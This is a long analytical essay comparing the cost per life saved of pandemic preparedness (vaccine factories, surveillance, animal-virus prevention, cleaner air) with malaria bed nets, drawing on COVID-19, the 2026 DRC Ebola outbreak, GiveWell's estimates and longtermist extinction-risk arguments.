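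HIV followed a similar course. Modellers warned that a six-month interruption in treatment could cause more than 500,000 extra deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. HIV testing fell by 22% in the countries that the Global Fund supports, but clinics kept most patients on treatment by giving them several months of pills at a time. AIDS deaths worldwide continued to fall. Childhood vaccination recovered more slowly. About 23 million children missed routine vaccines in 2020, 3.7 million more than in 2019. Measles deaths rose by 43% between 2021 and 2022, to 136,000, probably in part because of the missed vaccinations.

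For a regional outbreak like Ebola, the indirect deaths may roughly double the value of preventing it. They add much less to the value of preventing a pandemic like COVID-19, because 63,000 malaria deaths are under 1% of COVID-19's estimated death toll, and totals based on excess deaths already include them. A malaria donor can also fund extra stocks of drugs and plans for door-to-door delivery, which would protect malaria patients during an outbreak of almost any disease.

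### The Ebola outbreak and the UN meeting of 2026

On 15 May 2026, health authorities announced an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with eight confirmed cases. Commonly used Ebola tests initially failed to detect Bundibugyo virus, the cause of the outbreak and one of several viruses that cause Ebola. In June, WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) launched a six-month plan costing $518 million to support preparation and response across the continent (WHO, 2026). Donors had at first pledged $498 million, according to CP24's *WHO launches US$518 million plan to curb Africa Ebola outbreak* (2026), but the total fell to $315.8 million after some corrected their figures.

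By mid-July, two months into the DRC's Ebola outbreak, WHO had received only 40% of the $115 million it wanted for its own work, an official told a press briefing (UN Geneva, 2026). Pledges were no longer short by 24 September. *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC’s Ebola Outbreak* (Cullinan, 2026) put the total at more than $2.9 billion, with 7,820 confirmed cases and 3,779 deaths by that date. Confirmed cases had doubled every 13 days on average since May, though some of the early growth came from finding people who were already ill.

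In four months, donors had pledged about as much for one Ebola outbreak as the Pandemic Fund had attracted since 2022. The sum was three-quarters of what the world spends on malaria in a year. Congo has about 11% of the world's malaria deaths, or some 70,000 a year, so malaria has probably killed several times as many people there since May as Ebola has. An uncontrolled Ebola outbreak can grow much faster than malaria, which justifies spending more per death to stop it but is also a reason to have spent more before May.

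US funding has followed this cycle. The United States cut its health aid sharply in 2025 and announced its withdrawal from WHO, which contributed to a 21% cut in WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027. The Independent Panel warned in May 2025 that the Pandemic Fund's future would be uncertain if a $667 million US pledge did not materialise. Yet by September 2026 the United States had provided $887 million for the Ebola response and pledged another $267 million, more than any other donor.

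Germany, Britain and France had also been cutting aid. At the CSIS discussion in December 2025, five months before the outbreak, the biosecurity specialist Beth Cameron said the world was less prepared for a biological threat than at any time since before the September 2001 attacks. That was her judgement, and nobody has shown that the cuts delayed the discovery of this outbreak.

Pledges have not solved the problems facing the Ebola response. *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026) quoted the president of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, who said many front-line workers had "empty hands and empty pockets" despite the vast sums provided. Armed groups were also attacking towns and burning health facilities. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) counted 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17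 November, and Euronews' *Ebola outbreak kills more than 6,000 in DR Congo* (2026) reported on 30 November that deaths had passed 6,000.

Some of the gaps take years to close. *Emergency Funding Alone Is Insufficient to End Bundibugyo Virus* (allAfrica, 2026), Africa CDC's summary of a *Lancet* comment, mentions the lack of a test for Bundibugyo virus that staff could use close to patients, limited manufacturing outside a few places, and the weak purchasing power of the affected regions. Emergency money can speed up this work, but it can't supply a finished test on the day an outbreak begins.

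The use of essential health services has fallen again, by 42% between April and June in the main outbreak hotspots, according to UNICEF data in PMNCH's *As Ebola child deaths pass 300* (2026). Families were afraid of infection, and services such as vaccination and childbirth care had been disrupted. There is no estimate yet of the resulting deaths.

While the outbreak was growing, governments met at the UN on 25 September to agree a declaration on pandemics, but objections from the United States and a few other states prevented agreement that day (Fletcher, 2026, *UN Declaration On Pandemic Readiness Appears Headed For General Assembly Approval*). The General Assembly adopted the declaration, which is not legally binding, on 12 October by 153 votes to three, with two abstentions (Global Issues, 2026, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*).

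The UN's latest political declaration acknowledges a gap of $15 billion a year in preparedness funding, calls for vaccines, tests and treatments to be available within 100 days of a new threat, and schedules a review in about two years. Campaigners welcomed it in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026), but even they found few measurable commitments or deadlines. The UN's previous declaration, in 2023, recognised a need for an extra $10 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund has raised less than a third of one year's worth since it opened, so the new declaration is weak evidence that anyone will fill the gap.

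International Health Policies' *Equity with Accountability* (2026) criticised the declaration on different grounds. It asked who would judge whether an extra dollar for genomic surveillance saves more lives than a dollar for tuberculosis, maternal care or sanitation. It also warned that a donor might pay for a sequencing laboratory that then depends on foreign money for chemicals, software and repairs. If that money falls after the crisis, as it usually does, the laboratory could be idle when the next outbreak comes.

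### When to give

Donors can time some of their giving around a predictable funding cycle. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does three times as much good in a year when others give $0.9 billion as in one when they give $2.7 billion. Most of the slow work, such as training laboratory staff or testing a vaccine, also has to happen between crises. A donor who receives an inheritance during a pandemic could invest it and give it away over the following decade.

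Steady funding matters more for some projects than for others. A finished vaccine trial is still useful if funding then stops, but a surveillance team loses most of its value when its members leave for other jobs. A donor who cannot support such a team for many years should either find another donor who will or fund a project with a definite end.

One response to this cycle is to have plans ready for the short period when governments are willing to act. Officials in a crisis have little time to design new institutions, so they tend to choose from plans that already exist. In July 2015, towards the end of the West African Ebola epidemic, Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar proposed an international fund for vaccines against epidemic diseases. Governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in January 2017 with $460 million. In January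 2020, less than two weeks after scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including Moderna's.

Whether policy work is worth funding depends on its chance of success. Suppose a small team costs $1 million a year and a suitable crisis comes once a decade, so each opportunity costs $10 million. If having a plan ready gives a 5% chance of moving $1 billion to better uses, the expected gain is $50 million of better spending, five times the cost. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected gain is $5 million, half the cost. The example of CEPI suggests that the chance is sometimes high, but the $88.2 billion plan was detailed, had the president's support, and still failed only two years after COVID-19 arrived.

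Both approaches mostly call for giving before a crisis, since someone has to write the plans by then. Giving after an outbreak has become world news is usually the weakest option, except in the first few weeks. WHO's emergency fund, which releases money within days, paid out $55.5 million in 2024 but received only $22 million. Extra money there could have an effect long before large donors have settled their pledges. Governments can also arrange loans in advance that become available when an emergency begins, so they don't have to raise money in a panic.

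At the end of 2026, an Ebola outbreak is in the headlines and money for Ebola is relatively plentiful, but money for general preparedness is still scarce. A donor who gives to preparedness now is giving in a year when its funding is low.

A serious objection to this argument is that if preparedness lacks money because the public and politicians don't care about it, the work may also be harder. A government that ignores pandemics may let a donated laboratory decay, reject a well-written plan or refuse to buy the vaccine that a donor helped develop. Low spending would then be partly a sign of low tractability.

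The evidence on demand for preparedness money is mixed. Countries asked the Pandemic Fund for more than six times the grant money it had to give, which suggests that many projects are waiting. But countries have shown less interest in loans. Since October 2024, the International Monetary Fund has offered cheap loans that countries could use for preparedness, but by April 2025 no country's loan included preparedness. Only nine of the Inter-American Development Bank's 26 borrowing countries have agreed to its advance financing for health emergencies. Governments seem to want preparedness when someone else pays, as we would expect if they were free-riding.

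Political indifference therefore counts most against projects that need continued government funding. It matters less for work that donors can finish without a government, such as designing a better mask or taking a vaccine through early trials, though governments may still need to buy the resulting products. The aid cuts have hurt malaria programmes too, but a family can use a net for two years after a single donation, even if politicians lose interest in malaria.

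## What money buys in preparedness and in malaria control

GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $8,000 per life saved with nets is fairly narrow because it rests on randomised trials. Researchers mostly have to rely on models for preparedness, and their estimates run from about the same as nets to several hundred thousand dollars per life saved, depending on the programme and the assumptions.

### Nets: from the trials to a cost per life

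Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review, pooled 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants. Some trials randomised individuals and others randomised whole groups, such as villages. Twelve compared treated nets with no nets, and eleven compared them with untreated nets.

Five of the trials, with about 200,000 participants, compared child deaths with treated nets and with no nets. Deaths from all causes were 17% lower with nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%), or 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected. The evidence that the insecticide itself saves lives is weaker. In two trials that compared treated with untreated nets, child deaths were a third lower with treated ones, but the confidence interval ran from a 64% reduction to a 23% increase.

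GiveWell uses the trials to estimate the cost of saving a life in a particular place. The most recent calculation it has published in full, in GiveWell (2026), covers a $9.6 million grant for a net campaign in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Step | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Cost per child under five reached | $24 |
| Children under five reached | 400,000 |
| Share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% |
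| Additional children under a net | 300,000 |
| Years of protection | 1.5 |
| Yearly risk of dying from malaria | 1.1% |
| Reduction in that risk | 50% |
| Deaths averted among children under five | 2,500 |
| Cost per child death averted | $3,800 |

GiveWell then adds the lives saved among older people and makes further adjustments, some upward and some downward, including a 25% reduction for problems specific to the charity and the campaign. The resulting cost is $3,700 per life saved. GiveWell expects the $276 million grant covering the whole country to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100.

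The figures for Ituri imply 5.5 deaths averted a year per 1,000 children protected, almost exactly what the trials found. But Ituri is unusually deadly. At Zambia's yearly risk of 0.25%, the same nets would avert just over one death a year per 1,000 children.

The death rate is also the largest uncertainty in the Ituri estimate. GiveWell thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate is between 0.44% and 1.8%. That range alone would put the grant at 6 to 25 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, compared with a best guess of 16. Few deaths in rural Congo have a medically certified cause, so researchers have to model how many are due to malaria. GiveWell estimates that malaria contributes to 56% of deaths among under-fives in Congo, including indirect deaths, where malaria weakens a child who then dies of something else. Tissue samples from dead children in Sierra Leone, which has similar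 malaria, showed that malaria had contributed to 43% of the deaths.

Insecticide resistance is another concern, since all the trials took place between 1987 and 2001, before it was widespread. Cochrane's reviewers could not tell how much resistance matters, but did not think it justified downgrading the evidence. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the nets' effect by 5% to 30%, depending on the place and the type of net.

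GiveWell's researchers recently used a household survey from 2023 and 2024 to check whether nets still save lives in Congo. They compared children born in the year after a net campaign with those born just before it. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that mortality was 16% lower among the children born after a campaign. This is consistent with GiveWell's model, which implied a reduction of at most about 14%. But the confidence interval ran from a large reduction to a slight increase, so the survey can't rule out a much smaller effect.

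Nets also wear out faster than campaigns replace them. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign and about 50% did two years later, and it projects that 20% will after three years. GiveWell has therefore set aside money to repeat campaigns after 24 months instead of 30 in up to five of the worst-affected provinces.

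A donor also needs to know what other funders would have paid for. GiveWell reduced its estimate by 15% to account for this in a 2024 grant to Nigeria, but by only 4% for Ituri, because the Global Fund was cutting its budget and no other funder had shown interest. The nationwide Congo grant is harder to judge because GiveWell will provide about two-thirds of the money for nets there, and it admits that other funders might reduce their own commitments in response. There is still room for more money elsewhere, as the Against Malaria Foundation estimates that full coverage in 20 key countries would take at least another $1 billion a year.

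### Vaccine factories built in advance

It took about two years from the discovery of COVID-19 to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Most of that time was spent expanding production, since a new production line takes months to set up and needs skilled staff and its own regulatory approval. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) estimates the value of building the factories beforehand.

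They first estimated that pandemics will cost the world an average of $712 billion a year: $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost economic output, and $81 billion from lost schooling. The total is high mainly because they value each life at $1.3 million, a value that rises as incomes grow. Without that growth, the losses from deaths come to about $311 billion a year, equivalent to about 240,000 deaths at $1.3 million each. That number is a third of the lowest of the main estimates of pandemic deaths, and well below malaria's toll.

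The economists chose cautious assumptions. They used the curve Marani and colleagues fitted to past epidemics, but assumed that no pandemic could be more intense than the highest estimate for 1918. They also put the chance of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 at about 1% a year. Without the limit on intensity, the expected loss rises to about $1.5 trillion a year.

The proposed programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year after that. Governments would pay companies to build extra factories and keep them ready, and between pandemics the companies could use them to make other vaccines. When a new virus appeared, the factories would start making several candidate vaccines before anyone knew which ones worked. Much of that output would go to waste, so the programme needs capacity for 24 billion courses a year, several times the world's population. It would make it possible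 to vaccinate 70% of people worldwide within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments invested only once the pandemic began.

Glennerster and colleagues estimate the net gain at $504 billion in present value, counting only the next serious pandemic. The gain per dollar falls as the programme grows. The first $30 billion spent on construction brings a net gain of $303 billion, the next $30 billion adds $201 billion, and a further $53 billion adds another $201 billion.

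They don't give a cost per life saved, but we can estimate one. The programme's benefits are worth $539 billion before costs. If 73% of that comes from averted deaths, as it does for pandemic losses overall, the programme averts the equivalent of about 300,000 deaths today. It costs $35 billion more than waiting, so each death averted costs about $115,000, or more than 20 times as much as with nets.

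That figure depends heavily on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|
| Original model | $115,000 |
| Companies pay nothing to use the factories between pandemics | $450,000 |
| Future deaths count as much as present ones | $45,000 |
| Pandemics kill ten times as many people | $11,000 |
| Pandemics kill ten times as many people, and future deaths count fully | $4,500 |

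The original model assumes that companies' payments will cover 70% of the cost of the factories. This may be optimistic, because companies were already closing some of their COVID-19 vaccine capacity when the economists wrote. But multiplying deaths by ten is plausible, because it gives 2.4 million deaths a year, about what Madhav and colleagues estimate. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, the factories save lives about as cheaply as nets.

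Companies have little reason to build this capacity. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while an earlier study estimated that in early 2021, the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society. Countries have more reason to build it. Glennerster and colleagues calculate that the United States would gain $61 billion by building factories for its own population, even if no other country did. Free-riding therefore can't fully explain why there are so few spare vaccine factories.

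### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission is an international plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, works on the vaccines with a budget of about $300 million a year. Researchers develop and test vaccines in advance against families of viruses that are likely to cause pandemics. When a new member of a family appears, they can adapt a vaccine whose basic design and safety they already know.

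*Impact of the 100 Days Mission for Vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) models what would have happened if COVID-19 vaccines had met the mission's 100-day target. It estimates that 8.3 million deaths would have been averted, 4.8 million of them in low- and middle-income countries, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, where Barnsley was a research student. With more manufacturing and stronger health systems, the estimate rises to 11 million (VaccineNation). For comparison, WHO estimates 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

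Other models give very different results. Sharma and colleagues describe a comparison of a vaccine that takes 100 days with one that takes a year, in a pandemic that could kill 38 million people. The faster vaccine prevents 99% of the deaths. Yet in the model by Glennerster and colleagues, vaccinating the world seven months sooner avoids only about 6% of the expected losses from the next serious pandemic. They assume that vaccines can prevent at most half of the harm, because treatments and other measures may prevent some of it and many people may refuse vaccination.

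These models estimate what a fast vaccine would be worth, but not how likely CEPI's spending is to produce one. COVID-19 was a relatively easy case because researchers had already worked on SARS and the related disease MERS. *Geopolitical Risk is Undermining Global Pandemic Preparedness* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the secretariat tracking the mission considers the 100-day target currently impossible in many areas. Investment in research on these products was still declining in 2024, most steeply for treatments.

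### Finding outbreaks sooner

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, responders who start ten days sooner face a quarter as many infections.

Wastewater testing can provide some of that time. In several cities, it often revealed surges of the omicron variant of COVID-19 five to ten days before official case counts rose, according to Sharma and colleagues. But those laboratories were looking for a known virus. A city's sewage also shows a new infection only once many people have it, so sampling at airports and hospitals may work better. Sequencing samples from patients with severe lung infections could identify an unknown virus directly, but it costs more per person.

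Most evidence on surveillance programmes covers what they deliver, with little on the illness they prevent. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) counts more than 140,000 trained health workers and 12,000 improved facilities. Its most useful figure is how often countries met the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days, report it within one more, and start an effective response within another seven. Countries met all three deadlines in 52% of the 31 outbreaks they tracked, up from 14% in the previous report. This is encouraging, but the earlier report covered only a handful of outbreaks, and there is no comparison with countries that received no grant.

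Detection also achieves little if nobody acts. By mid-January 2020, evidence was growing that COVID-19 spread between people, but many health authorities waited for proof. South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan acted sooner and had less transmission that year. More recently, American officials knew that H5N1 bird flu had reached dairy cattle, but weak precautions on farms let it spread through herds.

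### Preventing infections from animals

Prevention could be better still if it stops a virus from reaching people at all. In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) proposed spending about $20 billion a year to monitor viruses in animals, control the wildlife trade and reduce deforestation. They calculated that this was about a twentieth of the value of the lives lost each year to new viruses from animals, even when they assigned each life a low value.

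But they had to assume how well it would work, so they considered reductions in risk of 10% and 50%. If pandemics kill 1.6 million people a year on average, a 10% reduction would cost $125,000 per death averted and a 50% reduction $25,000. Neither figure includes other benefits, such as the carbon that forests store.

Some parts of the plan are probably much better value than others. Keeping wild birds away from poultry reduces infection by a known route, whereas slowing deforestation means changing the economy of whole regions. Sharma and colleagues rate slowing deforestation as high-cost and livestock precautions as medium-cost, though these ratings come from expert opinion. The researchers also recommend compensating farmers fairly when officials kill their animals, since a farmer who expects to be ruined has good reason to hide an outbreak.

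### Cleaner indoor air

Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light reduce the amount of live virus in a room. They work against any airborne germ, including one that nobody has identified, and people don't have to change their behaviour. They could also prevent colds and flu every winter, so building owners may have reason to pay for them even if no pandemic comes.

The evidence for ultraviolet lamps in real buildings is promising but inconsistent. During a measles epidemic in 1941, about 13% of susceptible children caught the disease in Philadelphia classrooms with the lamps, compared with about 54% in classrooms without them. Effects were much weaker or absent in later school trials, possibly because children also infected one another on buses and at home. In a randomised trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found no clear reduction on their main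 measure, but about 12% fewer respiratory infections in a secondary analysis.

A small reduction in transmission may still be worthwhile. If each infected person passes a virus to an average of 1.1 others, cutting transmission by 12% brings that number below one, and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person infects three others, the outbreak keeps growing quickly after the same cut. Nobody has shown how much cleaner air in public buildings would slow a pandemic, so we can't yet reliably estimate its cost per life saved.

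### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 tested preparedness as a whole. In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, but both then reported more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with much lower scores.

In a *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

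A later analysis by Ledesma and colleagues (2023) in *BMJ Global Health* came to a different conclusion. They pointed out that low-scoring countries tend to have young populations and undercount deaths, both of which make their results look better. After adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths, they found lower mortality in countries with higher scores. Some of them had helped create the index, which is a reason for caution. The *Lancet* group had also adjusted for age and unreported infections, so the disagreement is not just about raw death counts.

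Together, the studies suggest that laboratories and plans probably help, but a government can have both and still respond badly. The studies don't show how many lives a donor would save by paying to improve a country's score.

### Putting the costs side by side

One way to compare preparedness with nets is to ask how cheap it would have to be. If a donor can save a life for $5,000 with nets, and pandemics kill 1.6 million people a year on average, preventing all of those deaths would have to cost less than $8 billion a year. Preventing a tenth of them would have to cost less than $800 million. These limits depend on the estimate of pandemic deaths:

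| Expected deaths per year | Most worth paying to prevent all of them | Most worth paying to prevent a tenth | Share of deaths CEPI must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (implied by Glennerster and colleagues) | $1.2 billion | $120 million | 25% |
| 720,000 (Fan and colleagues) | $3.6 billion | $360 million | 8% |
| 1.6 million (historical reanalysis) | $8 billion | $800 million | 4% |
| 2.5 million (Madhav and colleagues) | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 2% |

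The last column shows what CEPI's $300 million a year would have to achieve to match nets. Preventing 4% of pandemic deaths seems plausible if CEPI can deliver vaccines months sooner. But its vaccines also need factories, health workers and people willing to take them. If CEPI gets credit for all the lives saved, its costs should include a share of the spending on these. The vaccine factories and the $20 billion plan for animal viruses cost far more than the limits on most rows.

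The forum estimate mentioned earlier, that GiveWell's top charities are about four times as cost-effective as preparedness, goes a step further by estimating how much preparedness achieves. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Pandemics and epidemics kill an average of 1.61 million people a year.
2. Each death costs 42.4 DALYs, for a total of 68.2 million a year.
3. Each $1 billion spent per year on preparedness prevents 3.46% of this harm.
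4. A dollar therefore averts 0.00236 DALYs, compared with 0.00994 for GiveWell's top charities.

This works out at about $18,000 per death averted. The weak point is the 3.46%, which is the geometric mean of two very different figures, both based on assumptions, not measurements. One comes from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who extended a World Bank assumption that $250 billion of spending over a century would reduce deaths by 20%, or 8% per $1 billion a year. The other assumes that the $20 billion plan of Bernstein and colleagues prevents 30% of the harm, or 1.5% per $1 billion.

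Changing the assumptions about deaths and effectiveness gives these results for how many times as cost-effective GiveWell's charities are:

| Expected deaths per year | 1.5% prevented per $1 billion | 3.46% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720,000 | 22 | 9 | 4 |
| 1.61 million | 10 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 2.5 million | 6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Uncertainty about what preparedness achieves changes the result by a factor of more than five, while uncertainty about pandemic deaths changes it by a factor of three and a half. GiveWell's charities come out ahead in every case, but only barely in the one most favourable to preparedness. If pandemics cause 1.61 million deaths a year, $1 billion of yearly spending on preparedness would have to prevent about 15% of them to match GiveWell's charities.

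All nine results describe large programmes as a whole, and the best parts may be much more cost-effective. Screening orders for custom-made DNA, for instance, costs little compared with $20 billion a year. It is therefore reasonable to think that some preparedness projects are more cost-effective than nets, but someone still has to identify them and estimate what they achieve.

### What a government should buy and a donor should not

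Governments in rich countries often spend $1 million or more to save one of their citizens' lives. They base this on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate of $7.2 million for the United States, more than five times the world average.

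By that standard, vaccine factories are an excellent purchase. At $115,000 per death averted, $1 billion saves about 8,700 lives. If the government would otherwise have spent it on, for example, safer roads at $1 million per life, it would have saved 1,000. The economic gains alone are worth about four times the programme's cost, and a treasury, unlike a donor, would recover some of that money through taxes.

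A donor who would otherwise buy malaria nets gives up far more than the United States does. At $5,000 per life, her $1 billion would have saved 200,000 people. It can therefore be right for the United States to build the factories and wrong for her to fund them, even if both agree on every fact, because their money would otherwise go to different things. Few voters ask their government to count foreign lives equally, but a government that did would face the same choice as the donor.

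The donor may do better by trying to change what governments fund. Suppose a $10 million campaign could persuade a government to move $5 billion from programmes that save a life for $1 million to preparedness that saves one for $100,000. The money would then save 50,000 people instead of 5,000. If the campaign has a 5% chance of success, it saves an expected 2,250 lives at about $4,400 each, slightly better than nets. At a 1% chance, the cost rises to about $22,000 per life saved. The campaign needs about a 4.4% chance of success to match nets, and it succeeds only if the government would not have moved the money anyway.

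People who favour preparedness sometimes overlook that the same reasoning applies to malaria. An advocate who persuades the government to spend $226 million of the same money on nets also saves about 45,000 more lives, and has to move less than a twentieth as much money as an advocate for preparedness. The case for lobbying on pandemics instead depends on politicians being more willing to spend billions on protecting their own voters than hundreds of millions on children abroad. That seems likely after the aid cuts, but Congress has repeatedly refused to fund large preparedness plans too.

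A donor can avoid depending on politicians by paying for one-off work, such as designing a better filter, but the results can become obsolete. Many systems governments developed after the 2009 flu pandemic were useless by 2020, when far more people could work from home by video call and researchers could develop mRNA vaccines within months.

### A tested estimate against a speculative one

Suppose someone estimates, from a chain of guesses, that a preparedness project could save a life for $1,000, a fifth of the cost with malaria nets. A donor would be wrong to dismiss the project just because nobody has run a trial, or to take the $1,000 at face value.

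Suppose proposals like this either work as claimed, saving 1,000 lives per $1 million, or are ordinary projects that save ten. Nets save 200. If one proposal in ten works as claimed, the proposals save an average of 109 lives per $1 million, fewer than nets. If one in four does, they save about 258, more than nets. The two are equal when about 19% of the proposals work. The donor therefore needs to know how often such estimates are right, which is hard to learn for pandemic preparedness because pandemics are so rare.

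A donor who compares 50 rough estimates and picks the highest will probably pick one whose errors happened to be in its favour. Holden Karnofsky argued on GiveWell's blog in 2011 that donors should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected before seeing it, and adjust it further the less reliable it is. Both points matter much more for preparedness than for malaria nets, because large trials of nets leave less room for error.

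The estimate for nets also depends partly on judgement. The trials show that nets reduce deaths, but GiveWell has to make assumptions about the current death rate, other funders and the value of later income. For the Congo grant, GiveWell's middle range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, a factor of almost four. The preparedness estimates in the table above differ by a factor of about 18, even though the table varies only two of the assumptions.

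Donors can fund better evidence for some preparedness projects before funding the projects themselves. A trial of ultraviolet lamps in schools or care homes might cost a few million dollars and take two winters. If the lamps failed, health departments could avoid spending far more on them. If they worked, governments and employers would have a reason to buy them that doesn't depend on forecasts of the next pandemic.

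## How far the case depends on extreme pandemics and future generations

In most estimates, bed nets avert a death for less money than broad preparedness programmes do, but those estimates draw largely on pandemics like the ones in the historical record. Some supporters of preparedness worry more about a pandemic far worse than any in history, probably an engineered one. They can argue for preventing it because of the people it would kill, perhaps billions, counting those deaths just as we count malaria deaths. They can also argue from the loss of everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. A donor can accept the first argument and still reject the second.

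### The price of reducing extinction risk

In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried to estimate the cost of reducing the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. They had no historical cases, so they estimated the risk in three ways and described the results as rough guesses.

One estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. People who attend such a conference probably worry more than most people about such risks, and nobody had checked how well they forecast.

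They based another estimate on a risk assessment of research on viruses that could cause pandemics. It put the chance that an American laboratory accident would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied by four to cover laboratories in other countries. Then they assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. This gives a yearly risk of between 1 in 60 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

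They also extrapolated from past attacks and wars. In records of chemical and biological terrorism, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds for the deadliest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack that deadly leads to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000. A similar calculation for wars gives 1 in 2 million. These estimates extrapolate very far beyond past events. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents they cite, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, with five deaths.

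For the cost, they used the $250 billion programme mentioned earlier, which would keep human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards for a century. They assumed it would cut extinction risk by only 1%, compared with 20% for ordinary outbreaks, because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. The cost per life-year saved is then

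C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of extinctions in a century, L is the number of life-years lost in one, and R is the 1% reduction in risk. For L, they assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, which is roughly 10¹⁶ life-years. With N at 0.00014, the figure from past terrorism, the programme saves 14 billion life-years at about $18 each.

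| Basis of the risk estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with 5% yearly discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Nets cost about $100 per life-year if they save a life for $5,000 and that person lives another 50 years. Preventing extinction looks cheaper than nets on most of these estimates, but only if future life-years are not discounted. At a 5% discount rate, a life-year a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of one today, and the costs rise about ten-thousandfold. The result therefore depends most on the size of the future, L, although estimates of the chance of extinction also vary by a factor of more than 10,000. No direct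 evidence supports the 1% reduction, and if the true figure is 0.1%, every cost in the table is ten times higher.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. But they compare it only with preventing biological attacks that kill at most 100,000 people, and the same clinics and laboratories would also stop natural pandemics. If natural pandemics kill 1.6 million people a year on average, preventing 20% of those deaths for a century saves 32 million people, or 1.6 billion life-years at 50 years each. The programme would then cost about $160 per life-year, even without counting the benefit of preventing extinction. Adding the benefit to future generations multiplies the programme's value by between 1.1 and 10 on the laboratory, terrorism and war estimates. That benefit is hundreds of times larger than the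 benefit of preventing ordinary pandemics only on the survey estimate.

### The case for counting future people

*Strong longtermism* is the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future, roughly a century from now and beyond. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues for this view by adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live, weighted by probability. On this count, the future could contain so many people that even a tiny change in the chance of extinction outweighs anything we can do for people now.

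They compared pandemic spending directly with spending on bed nets. They left out the survey and averaged Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower risk estimates to get a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction over the next century. They kept the assumption that spending $250 billion would reduce that risk by 1%. At $4,000 per life saved, bed nets save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Expected number of future people | Future lives gained per $100 of pandemic spending |
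|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 200 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 200 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 0.02 |

Nets do slightly better on the restricted estimate, even though that estimate assumes 10 billion people a century for a million years. The low estimate requires only a one in a billion chance that people settle the Solar System. Preparedness therefore beats nets by a wide margin only if we give some weight to futures in which people spread beyond Earth or create conscious software. Greaves and MacAskill add that a programme aimed specifically at preventing extinction would probably do better than one that strengthens health systems in general. They leave out the long-run effects of saving children from malaria, which could raise the value of nets.

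The moral premise is that it would be an enormous loss if future people never existed. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that many people reject this. Someone may think we should make people's lives go well without thinking we have a duty to create more people. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill everyone alive, but L would shrink from 10¹⁶ life-years to a few hundred billion.

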